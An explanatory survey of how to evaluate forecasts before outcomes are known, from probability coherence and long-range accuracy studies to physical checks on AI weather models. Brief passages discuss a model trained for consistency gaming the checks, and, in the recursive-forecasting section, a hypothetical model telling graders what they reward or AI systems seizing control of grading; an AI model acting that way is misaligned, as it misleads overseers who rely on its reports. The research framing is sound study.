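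AICON is the German weather service's machine-learned model. In April 2026 it had a lower flip-flop index than ICON, the service's physics-based model, for wind, humidity, pressure and rain. Its developers suggest that steadier forecasts may seem more trustworthy and help users make decisions. But AICON had been less accurate than ICON at forecasting surface pressure more than about two days ahead. AICON's forecasts are also smoother, which may partly explain why they change less.

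Forecasts can be too stable. Suppose new evidence should raise a forecast from 40% to 80%, but the forecaster goes to 60% this week and 80% next week to avoid alarming her client. Her total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 0.08 instead of 0.16, and anyone who knows her habit can predict the second step. The client also spends a week with a forecast that the forecaster herself doesn't believe.

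It is also unclear whether jumps between runs help to predict the weather. Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) report in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?* that earlier research had never found that they do. The usual approach is to combine recent runs into one ensemble. The European Centre (ECMWF) similarly advises forecasters to treat each new run as one possible solution alongside other recent runs.

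### Coherent, steady and wrong

A forecaster can pass both kinds of check and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Her forecasts are coherent. If she never changes her mind, her movement and fall in uncertainty are both zero, so she also passes the revision test until the outcomes arrive.

Less absurd forecasters can also pass these checks. Someone who says 50% until the question is resolved has a total movement of 0.25. Someone who ignores half the relevant news but interprets the rest correctly will also revise her forecasts in the right pattern. A model with a detailed but mistaken theory of the economy could give coherent probabilities for every question about 2040 and update them sensibly within that theory.

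Failing a check is stronger evidence than passing one. A clear logical violation proves that at least one of the forecasts needs to change, although it doesn't show which one. But a forecaster who fails may still be more accurate than one who passes. Probabilities of 90% for an event and 15% for its negation are incoherent because they add up to 105%, but if the event happens, they score much better than 50% and 50%.

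### Training a model to pass

Developers can use these checks in training, since they need no outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for forecasts that give bettors no guaranteed profit. Training a model's earlier forecasts to match its later ones would similarly target predictable revisions. Either method could remove real errors, but the link between consistency and accuracy has been observed mostly in models not trained to pass the checks, and it may be weaker in models that were.

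Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on consistency checks without forecasting better. They found signs of this without retraining a model. They built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them agree. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program targeted, but not reliably better on other checks or on accuracy.

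*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that training with an incoherence penalty and a Brier score term removed the incoherence and also improved accuracy on factual questions. But the Brier term accounted for a meaningful share of the improvement in handling negations. The paper also found that larger models seemed more coherent partly because they gave more extreme probabilities, which its measure couldn't distinguish from real coherence.

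Improvements in consistency are better evidence when developers train only on outcomes, because the consistency checks remain a separate test. Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on the outcomes of settled questions, and its long-term forecasts became much more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a similar result from another team.

Developers who train for consistency can preserve some of that independence by keeping certain types of check out of training. They might train on negations and deadlines and test on conditional probabilities. They should also confirm that Brier scores improve on questions that resolve soon, because a model that always assigns 50% would pass every negation check.

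## Stand-ins for an outcome that is years away

Consistency checks can prove that some of a forecaster's probabilities for 2040 are wrong, but they can't show that the rest are accurate. An evaluator who wants evidence of accuracy before then needs something else to observe in place of the outcome. The simplest choice is the forecaster's record on questions that have already settled.

### Does a good short-range record carry over?

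*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) cites growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, meaning that people who forecast well one year usually forecast well the next. But the tournament it studied used questions that settled within weeks or months, and much less is known about delays of ten years. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study of long-range forecasts that the funder commissioned was hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade.

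In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2020) analysed about 90,000 forecasts from Metaculus and PredictionBook, websites where people record forecasts as a hobby. Half had delays of about four months or less, and the longest delay was ten years. Accuracy barely depended on delay. The correlation between delay and Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. PredictionBook forecasts made less than a year ahead had an average score of 0.162, while those made more than five years ahead averaged 0.140.

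Long-range forecasts can score better than short-range ones because people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose a site's users have a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.20 on close elections a month ahead. On changes to national borders, they score 0.03 a month ahead and 0.06 five years ahead. If they mostly ask about elections a month ahead and borders five years ahead, the five-year forecasts will look much better, although borders get harder to predict with delay. To separate delay from difficulty, niplav compared forecasts on the same question. Earlier forecasts were less accurate on both sites, by 0.002 to 0.003 for each extra day. The direction is what one would expect, but those slopes can't hold for long, since in about a year they would take a perfect score close to the worst possible one.

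Another problem is that these analyses measure delay from the forecast to the day the question settled, which can depend on the outcome. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 settles early if it happens in 2022, but stays open until 2030 if it never happens. Questions with long delays will therefore include too many that ended in "no". This may partly explain why PredictionBook users overestimated the chance of distant events. The best simple correction lowered a 60% forecast to about 55% for delays under a year and to about 41% for delays over five years.

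In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about fixed periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. They graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the second group also forecast which borders would change. The reference in the table is a forecaster who always states the frequency that later occurred, which nobody could have known at the time.

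| Subject | Delay | Events that happened | Reference's Brier score | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Brier scores got worse with delay, but so did the reference's, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which moves the base rate closer to 50%. Skill relative to the reference is therefore more informative. On borders, skill fell from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' skill was still about a half at 25 years.

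*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, using the area under the relative operating characteristic curve. For nuclear weapons, the specialists' area fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, the area fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The researchers suggest that the causes of proliferation are more regular, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

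So a forecaster's advantage at five years can last for 25, at least on some subjects, but the evidence is thin. The specialists' success depends on just India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid.

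Even if a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones, it may not help with a particular long-term question. The nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, compared with 13% for the others, and scored better because there was no war. For the next hundred years, the specialists gave 40% and the others 42%, so knowing which group had done better would hardly change anyone's estimate of the hundred-year risk.

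### Questions that haven't settled yet

An evaluator can also learn something from long-range questions while most of them are still open. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within ten years, and a rival gives each 90%. The first forecaster is right about the frequency, since 40 of the events happen, spread evenly over the decade. After two years, eight questions have settled, all as "yes".

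| Questions scored | Brier score of the 40% forecasts | Brier score of the 90% forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 settled after two years | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| All 100 after ten years | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Scoring only the settled questions makes the overconfident rival look almost perfect. The same bias affects recalibration and backtests on questions that settled early. Counting the 92 open questions as "no" would cause the opposite error, because a forecast of 8% would then score best.

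Forecasts for fixed interim dates avoid both errors, as recalibration does. If both forecasters expect the events to be spread evenly over time, the first gives each event an 8% chance of happening within two years, and the rival gives it 18%. Across all 100 two-year questions, the first forecaster scores 0.074 and the rival 0.084, which ranks them correctly.

The difference is small because the forecasters disagree by only 10 percentage points about the first two years, but by 50 about the decade. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluator would need about 230 independent questions after two years, compared with about 30 after ten. The evaluator can therefore shorten the wait by asking more questions.

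#### Borrowing from survival analysis

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive. They know only that these patients survived at least until then, and they call such data censored. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored data, can also score forecasts about when something will happen.

Let F(t) be the forecast probability that an event happens within t years, and let f(t) be the forecast probability per year at that time. The evaluator takes stock after c years. If the event happened at time T, the forecaster's score is −log f(T). If it hasn't happened yet, her score is

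−log(1 − F(c)),

which is based on the probability she gave to its not having happened by then. This is the logarithmic score, applied to what the evaluator can see after c years. In the example, the first forecaster gives each event 4% a year and the rival gives it 9%. On the eight settled questions alone, the rival still does better, with 2.41 against 3.22. Once the evaluator includes the 92 open questions, the first forecaster averages 0.33 and the rival 0.38.

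Evaluators can check calibration in a similar way, even if they wrote the questions in different years. Suppose 100 questions were written at least a year ago, and 4 of the events happened in the first year. Only 50 of the questions are at least two years old. Of those 50 events, 2 happened in the first year, and 2 of the remaining 48 happened in the second. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the shares of questions that stayed open through each year, 96/100 × 46/48 = 0.92. By this estimate, about 8% of the events happen within two years, which evaluators can compare with the forecasts.

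These methods assume that the reason for a missing outcome has nothing to do with what the outcome would have been. A trial that loses track of its sickest patients will overestimate survival. An evaluator who cancels questions when a company closes or a government stops publishing statistics may introduce a similar bias.

Scores based on the early years also don't measure how well a forecaster predicts the later ones. One forecaster may expect all 40 events to happen in the last three years of the decade, while another expects none to happen. Both give every event a 0% chance of happening in the first two years, so they get the same score for those years.

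### Milestones

An evaluator can test beliefs about later years by asking about events that should happen sooner if those beliefs are right. Someone who expects respiratory infections to halve by 2040 probably expects a promising vaccine or air-cleaning trial well before then. If no such trial has succeeded by 2030, that counts against their view.

How much it counts depends on the link between the milestone and the outcome. Let m be the probability of the milestone, a the probability of the outcome if the milestone happens, and b its probability otherwise. The forecast for the outcome should then be

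b + (a − b)m.

Suppose infections have a 15% chance of halving by 2040 if the trial succeeds and a 4% chance if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the trial a 27% chance of success should then give the outcome 7%. If the right probability for the trial was 47%, she was off by 20 points on the trial but by only about 2 on the outcome. In general, if the outcome has probability a when the milestone is reached and b when it isn't, an error in the milestone forecast worsens the expected Brier score for the outcome by only (a − b)² times as much as it does for the milestone, or about an eightieth as much in this example. A forecaster could therefore be excellent at predicting trials and still add very little to what anyone knows about whether infections will halve by 2040.

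The milestone also doesn't test whether a and b are right, and mistakes in them can matter more. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first gives the state a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The second reverses those two probabilities, so both forecasts come to 18%.

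North Korea survived, so the second forecaster scored much better on that milestone, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.64. But North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Given that the state survived, the first forecaster's theory implied a 90% chance of a bomb, and the second's implied only 20%. An evaluator who used the milestone to choose between them would have picked the forecaster who was less accurate about the bomb.

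She can reduce this risk by asking for a and b as well as m before the milestone settles, then checking whether each forecaster revises as promised. A milestone is most useful when we already know from many similar cases how often it leads to the outcome. Such cases are rare for the one-off events that people most want to forecast decades ahead.

### Grading against other forecasters

When there is no good milestone, an evaluator can compare forecasts with other people's. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to work hard and forecast honestly, her best guess about their median is usually her best guess about the truth.

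Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another can also win without careful work. In the researchers' example, three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all do careful work and answer 500 million. They could also all answer 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work at all, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change her answer. The researchers propose making sure everyone knows that at least one person will do the work properly.

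They tested the method in June 2021, on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. They measured errors relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better. The median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the group rewarded for closeness to the superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group.

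The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), but the standard errors were about 0.05 in each group, so reciprocal scoring could still have lost half the benefit of ordinary scoring. The accuracy group did significantly better (p = 0.03) on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts. That measure is hard to interpret because it isn't proper. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five points in the forecast range, so people could improve their expected score by giving too narrow a range.

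In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without various policies. The two largely agreed, and Karger, Monrad and colleagues think the teams' recommendations hold up well in hindsight. Nobody can fully check this, because most of those policies were never tried in the form described. Only the first study includes a direct comparison with outcomes, and the delay there was less than four weeks.

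#### The reward for conformity

The main danger is that forecasters will say what they expect others to say. The researchers' own model shows how. If a forecaster puts weight α on being right and weight π on matching the others, her best report is

(α × her estimate + π × what she expects the others to say) / (α + π).

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance but expects the other forecasters to say 30%. If matching them matters four times as much to her as being right, she will report 26%. The forecasters most likely to notice a shared mistake therefore have a reason to hide it.

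The same applies to information that only one person has. The researchers reply that in large teams somebody else will probably find it too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the team will miss it only about 0.5% of the time. But the chances may not be independent. Language models trained on much the same text may contain the same information and make the same mistakes, and two copies of one model could agree almost perfectly without being accurate.

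*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends using such measures to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. An organiser could mix in questions that settle soon, without telling forecasters which questions she will grade against actual outcomes. Forecasters would then have a reason to be accurate on every question, though this wouldn't reveal mistakes that everyone makes only about the distant future.

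### Proxy scoring rules

Another method is to keep the usual scoring formula but replace the outcome with an estimate of its probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, show when this preserves the incentive to be honest. Let q be the true probability, p the forecast and z the estimate, or proxy. If the proxy is too high by e on average and has variance v, the expected score is

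(p − q − e)² + v.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and the proxy has bias e, the best report is q + e, so an honest report is best only if the proxy is unbiased (e = 0). An unbiased proxy can still be wrong in individual cases. The outcome itself is an unbiased proxy, because events with a 30% chance are recorded as 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest.

However, outcomes are very noisy proxies for an event's probability. If an event has a 30% chance, its outcome has a variance of 0.21. An unbiased estimate of that chance that is typically off by 10 percentage points has a variance of 0.01, so an evaluator using such estimates would need about 1/21 as many questions to compare two forecasters. When there are few questions, a good proxy can be more useful than the outcomes themselves.

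Witkowski and colleagues tested this on 5,728 forecasts that 426 people made about 98 geopolitical questions in 2013–14. In place of each outcome, they used the average forecast, pushed away from 50% by the formula y²/(y² + (1 − y)²), which turns 70% into 84%. This adjustment often helps because each forecaster has only part of the evidence, which makes the average too cautious. Scores based on this proxy predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on actual outcomes did, and were competitive with them when there were few questions.

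Those questions all closed within a year. The crowd's forecasts may be much more biased at longer delays, as they seem to have been on PredictionBook. If the crowd says 40% when the true chance is 30%, the proxy score will rank a forecaster who says 40% above one who says 30%, and collecting more questions will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Forecasters who know that their own average is the proxy can also all score well by agreeing on a number, as they can with reciprocal scoring.

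### Recursive forecasting

Recursive forecasting, a method proposed in 2026, grades each forecast against a later one and only the last against the actual outcome. Arun published the proposal on the forum LessWrong and credits most of the ideas to Alex. The method is meant for a hypothetical model that can forecast well but pursues only rewards it will get soon. If asked about an event ten years away, such a model might give whatever answer its graders would rate highly today.

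Each month, the developer instead has the model predict the answer it will give the next month. If the model's answer is 40% in January and 46% in February, January's squared error is 0.06², or 0.0036. This continues until the outcome is known, when the developer grades the final forecast against it.

In theory, the model's best strategy is then to report its honest probability at every step. This holds for the final forecast because only the outcome determines its grade. Each earlier forecast should be the model's best guess about the next one. For a rational forecaster, that guess equals its current honest probability, by the martingale property.

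#### Temporal-difference learning

The method closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train AI systems when rewards come late. A chess program, for example, can learn from how its assessment changes after each move without waiting for the end of the game. If V(s) is its estimate of how good situation s is, and s′ is the next situation, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

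Here r is any reward received at that step, γ is the weight on future rewards and α sets the size of the correction. For forecasts, γ is 1 and r is zero until the question settles, when the outcome replaces the next estimate. With α = 0.1, a forecast of 40% followed by one of 46% moves to 40.6%. The two methods differ mainly in purpose. Temporal-difference learning makes a system better at predicting, while Arun hopes to get honest answers from a model that can already predict well, perhaps even before any training. Arun's method requires the model to believe that the developer will carry out the later grading.

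#### The last link

The whole chain depends on the final grade, because without it a model could answer 50% every month and never be marked wrong. The grade must also measure what the developer cares about. In Arun's example, a developer asks which method will be best at detecting misaligned AI systems, but measures success on models deliberately made misaligned for testing. The model would then be rewarded for naming the method that will do best on those test models, even if that method would miss real misalignment. The scheme also fails if other AI systems might control the grading by the time the question settles, or if the forecasts change the outcome.

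#### How bias builds up

Some errors enter the chain only once. If nobody can predict an election well, for example, splitting the forecast into monthly steps doesn't make it any worse. But a small bias at every step adds up. Suppose the model expects its next forecast to be m, and chooses p to minimise

(p − m)² − kp,

where k is a slight preference for high numbers. Its best choice is p = m + k/2. If k is 0.01, each forecast is half a percentage point higher than the model expects the next one to be. Over ten yearly steps, this adds 5 points to the first forecast. Over 120 monthly steps, it adds 60, so an event with a 20% chance would start at 80%. With the logarithmic score, a similar preference multiplies the odds at each step, and Arun notes that the bias then grows exponentially.

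Training should reduce this kind of bias, because the bias produces a visible error at every step. Forecasts would fall by an average of half a point a month, which the revision test could detect. If monthly changes typically have a standard deviation of 5 points, an evaluator would need about 780 independent revisions for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With enough questions, she could have that many after the first month.

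If a mistake stays the same from month to month, the evaluator would not notice it until the question settles, as with the revision test. Even then, a single outcome would reveal little, and she would need many such ten-year chains to discover the problem.

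## Physical-consistency checks on machine-learned weather models

Meteorologists can also check a forecast against the laws of physics before they know the outcome. Air can't vanish, and away from the equator the wind has to fit the pressure pattern. A forecast that breaks such a rule is wrong somewhere, just as a set of incoherent probabilities is. These checks matter more for machine-learned models than for physics-based ones, because a machine-learned model can produce physically impossible weather even when its average error is small.

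### Why an accurate forecast can be impossible

Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 20 metres per second to one of two otherwise calm towns, and each town is equally likely. The table shows the squared error of three forecasts, added up over both towns.

| Forecast | If the storm hits A | If the storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s in A, calm in B | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Calm in both | 400 | 400 | 400 |
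| 10 m/s in both | 200 | 200 | 200 |

As with heavy rain, a forecaster who puts a storm in the wrong town incurs a double penalty, one for the missed storm and one for the false alarm. She scores best by forecasting a moderate wind in both towns, although she knows that won't happen. That forecast also has too little energy, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the wind speed. With two possible towns, the best-scoring forecast has half the storm's energy. With ten, it is 2 metres per second everywhere and has a tenth of the energy.

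Developers trained most of the early AI weather models to minimise squared or absolute errors, so the models learned to blur in this way. Training on absolute error can even remove the storm, since with ten possible towns the best forecast by that measure is no storm in any of them. The blurring usually gets worse the further ahead the model forecasts, as the storm's position becomes less certain. Ensembles trained on the CRPS can avoid it, because each run can put the storm in one town as long as the town varies between runs.

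### Built-in and learned physics

A physics-based model respects certain balances because its developers wrote them into its equations, so if it violates one, they know they made a mistake in the design or the code. A learned model picks up a balance only to the extent that doing so helped it fit the training data. Bröcker and colleagues call such behaviour "innate" in physics-based models and "acquired" in learned ones. An evaluator can confirm that a learned model kept a balance in every past case she tried, but nothing in the model's structure guarantees that it will do so in the next one.

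Rare weather is the greatest concern because the training data contain few examples of it, but AI models can also have trouble with fairly ordinary types of storm. The models that underestimated Storm Ciarán's winds predicted the storm's track and large-scale structure well but not its smaller, most damaging features, although storms that form in a similar way are common in ERA5. Bröcker and colleagues conclude that AI forecasts need to be evaluated at least as thoroughly as physics-based ones, and arguably more thoroughly.

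Physics-based models also have limits. They use simplified formulas for clouds and other processes too small for their grids to resolve, and a model can conserve mass perfectly and still forecast rain in the wrong country.

### Nine checks on five models

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) applied nine physical checks to ten-day forecasts by five models, with forecasts starting on each of the 366 days of 2020. HRES is physics-based, and Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi are learned. The fifth, NeuralGCM, is a hybrid that solves physical equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. The four models with learned parts date from 2022 to 2024, and none of the forecasts was an ensemble.

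#### Mass, water and energy

Surface pressure divided by the strength of gravity gives the mass of air above each square metre. Kasteleyn and colleagues subtracted the water vapour, added up the remaining dry air over the globe, and fitted a straight line to the total over the ten days. The slope should be zero, because nothing creates or destroys dry air in that time.

Water vapour does change, through evaporation and rain, so for water they measured how far each model's trend departed from ERA5's. They did the same for total energy, which for each kilogram of air is

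c_pT + Φ_s + L_vq + ½(u² + v²).

The terms stand for heat, height, the latent heat in water vapour, and wind. The table gives the drifts in per cent per day. FuXi is missing because the archive had no humidity data for it.

| Model | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 |

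GraphCast's loss of dry air hardly matters over ten days, but at the same rate it would lose about 1% of the atmosphere in a year. Pangu-Weather would run out of water vapour in about a year. Neither model was designed for such long runs, but climate emulators have to run for decades.

The physics-based model, HRES, isn't perfect either, and its energy strayed further from ERA5's than GraphCast's did. GraphCast's success may be partly luck, because errors in different forms of energy can cancel in the total. Its extra water vapour should have raised its energy by roughly 0.004% a day, so its other forms of energy must have fallen by more than that.

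NeuralGCM's near-perfect result for dry air is also weak evidence. The archive did not include the model's surface pressure, so the researchers used ERA5's instead, and the check could therefore hardly have detected a loss of dry air in NeuralGCM. They acknowledge that this is no longer a strict test of the model's own mass and energy budgets.

#### Energy at different scales

To measure blurring, Kasteleyn and colleagues split the wind field at an altitude of about 5.5 kilometres into waves of different lengths and compared the energy at each wavelength with ERA5's. A model's effective detail is the wavelength below which it keeps less than half of ERA5's energy. The table gives this wavelength in kilometres, and smaller values mean less blurring.

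| Model | 12 hours ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

HRES and NeuralGCM kept all the detail that their grids allow. GraphCast's effective resolution coarsened from 320 to 1,127 kilometres, so by the tenth day its forecasts had lost most of the energy in features the size of a large storm. It probably blurred more than Pangu-Weather partly because its developers trained it on forecasts up to three days ahead, when the positions of weather features are less certain.

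The half-energy threshold is a judgement call. With a 90% threshold, NeuralGCM's figure at ten days would be 2,502 kilometres, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,668.

Two further checks cover all wavelengths. The spectral residual is the typical difference between the logarithms of the model's energy and ERA5's, so a 50% shortfall counts equally at every scale. The spectral divergence ignores total energy and measures how far the energy would have to shift between scales to match ERA5. FuXi did worst on both at ten days. It had too much energy at the finest scales, which may be artificial noise between neighbouring grid points.

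#### Wind, pressure and temperature

Away from the equator, the force that pushes air towards low pressure roughly balances the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation. Large-scale winds therefore blow along lines of equal pressure, at a speed that depends on how steeply the pressure changes. Meteorologists usually express this through the height at which pressure falls to a given value. The balanced wind speed is

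g × slope of that surface / f,

where g is the strength of gravity and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude. At 45 degrees, a drop of 100 metres over 500 kilometres implies a wind of about 19 metres per second.

Real winds depart from this balance, especially in storms, so a perfect match would be unrealistic. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore calculated the typical departure in each forecast and subtracted the typical departure in ERA5. At ten days the excess was 0.2 metres per second for HRES, 1.8 for Pangu-Weather and 2.1 for GraphCast. NeuralGCM was slightly too balanced, at −0.5. FuXi's excess was 28.8, so its winds were largely unrelated to its pressure field. Noise may explain much of this excess, because the slope of the pressure field depends on differences between neighbouring points.

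The vertical check uses the fact that warm air takes up more room. Between the levels where pressure is 850 and 500 hectopascals (roughly 1.5 and 5.5 kilometres up), the layer's thickness should be

R × T × ln(850/500) / g,

where R is the gas constant for dry air and T is the layer's average temperature, adjusted for moisture. If the layer warms by one degree, it should get about 15.5 metres thicker. All five models broke this rule less than ERA5 does. Kasteleyn and colleagues take this as a sign of smoothing, but they also say that most of ERA5's own imbalance is an artefact of how its makers combine observations and interpolate between levels. A model that leaves out such artefacts isn't necessarily less realistic.

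The last check compares how quickly temperature falls with height in the tropics and in the middle latitudes of each hemisphere. All the models came broadly close to ERA5, and Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM appeared to beat HRES. HRES came first when the reference was the European Centre's operational analysis instead. The ranking of NeuralGCM and HRES on the spectral residual, where lower is better, also reversed. At ten days, NeuralGCM scored 0.32 and HRES 0.67 against ERA5, but NeuralGCM scored 0.35 and HRES 0.15 against the operational analysis. NeuralGCM was trained on ERA5, while HRES starts from the operational analysis, so each model did better against the data it was closest to. The main trends, such as GraphCast's growing blur, were the same with both references.

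#### Physical realism and ordinary accuracy

Ordinary error scores mostly miss what these checks measure. Across Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts, the rank correlations between the physical measures and the root-mean-square error were usually weak, and the strongest was 0.49. But this comparison covers good and bad days for one model, so it doesn't show whether more realistic models forecast better. The archive also lacked rain and evaporation data for some models, so the researchers couldn't check whether the water a model loses from the air falls as rain.

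### Newer ensemble models

Newer models blur much less. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined 50-run ensembles from GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the European Centre's AIFS-ENS and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. The first three, which are purely data-driven, had realistic amounts of energy at every scale over the five days tested. NeuralGCM's ensemble had too little at wavelengths below about 570 kilometres.

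The data-driven models did worse on how energy moves between scales. In the atmosphere, energy on balance passes from smaller to larger features. Small-scale energy fell accordingly over four and a half days in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, but it built up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS and stayed roughly constant in FourCastNet 3. NeuralGCM's ensemble came closest to the expected fall. A possible cause is the random noise that makes the runs differ, which is unrelated from one point to the next in GenCast and AIFS-ENS but varies smoothly across the map in FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM.

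Chen and colleagues used only one start date, 26 June 2021, so the details could differ in other weather. The physics-based ensemble also began from different initial states, with their own small-scale noise, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, the result shows that one check isn't enough, because a model can have the right amount of energy at each scale on every day of the forecast without moving it correctly between scales.

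### Disturbing a model on purpose

Evaluators can also change a model's starting state and see whether the forecast responds as theory predicts. They don't need an observed outcome to do this, and they can test the model on states that never occurred in its training data.

#### Tiny errors

In physics-based models, a tiny error grows rapidly where there are thunderstorms and can completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. It then spreads to larger scales, and after about two weeks it affects even planet-sized weather patterns. Smaller initial errors grow faster at first, so each further improvement in measurement helps less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

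Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the effect. Tiny errors grew so slowly in the model that there seemed to be no limit to how far ahead weather could be predicted. They later tested six AI models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They started each model from five nearly identical states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty about the initial weather. None of the models behaved realistically. Some showed no rapid error growth. Others did, but only because of numerical noise, and in some cases the result depended on the type of processor used.

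This flaw has little effect on current forecasts, because errors in today's initial states are still large. In earlier work, Selz and others estimated that the butterfly effect would dominate only once those errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. But anyone who used these AI models to estimate how much forecasts could improve with better observations would greatly overestimate the improvement.

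Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the flaw helps explain why AI models forecast so well. Training data such as ERA5 leave out the small, fast processes through which errors grow. The models learn the average effect of those processes on large-scale weather, but not the rapid error growth they cause.

The researchers tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on the full data showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

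Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. It comes in four versions, which step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Small errors grew much more realistically in the one-hour version, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Some of that loss may instead come from the number of steps, since the one-hour version needs 24 times as many and each step adds its own error.

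Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier weather, so physics-based calculations quickly break down when run in reverse. The learned model stayed skilful for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards. It had evidently learned a smoother, more reversible atmosphere than the real one. That may be acceptable for forecasting next week's pressure patterns, but the researchers suspect that the missing physics matters most for long-term climate emulation.

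#### Large disturbances

Pangu-Weather did much better with the larger, local disturbances that Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They held the model's atmosphere at its seasonal average, which is smoother than any day in the training data, and changed one thing at a time. The effects spread outwards at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected the whole globe to respond at once because nothing in the training prevented it.

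In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure surface that lies 5.5 kilometres above the North Pacific but left the wind unchanged. Air began to flow towards the low and reached about 10 metres per second after three hours. It gradually turned to the right, as the Coriolis effect requires, and after six hours was blowing almost parallel to the lines of equal height. When they repeated the experiment at the equator, where the Coriolis effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

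The researchers also added weak areas of low pressure to the simulated tropical Atlantic. Only those deeper than about 5 hectopascals grew rapidly into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air, even a strong disturbance died away, as expected, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. Steady heating in the tropics and a disturbance in the Pacific jet stream also produced the expected waves and storms.

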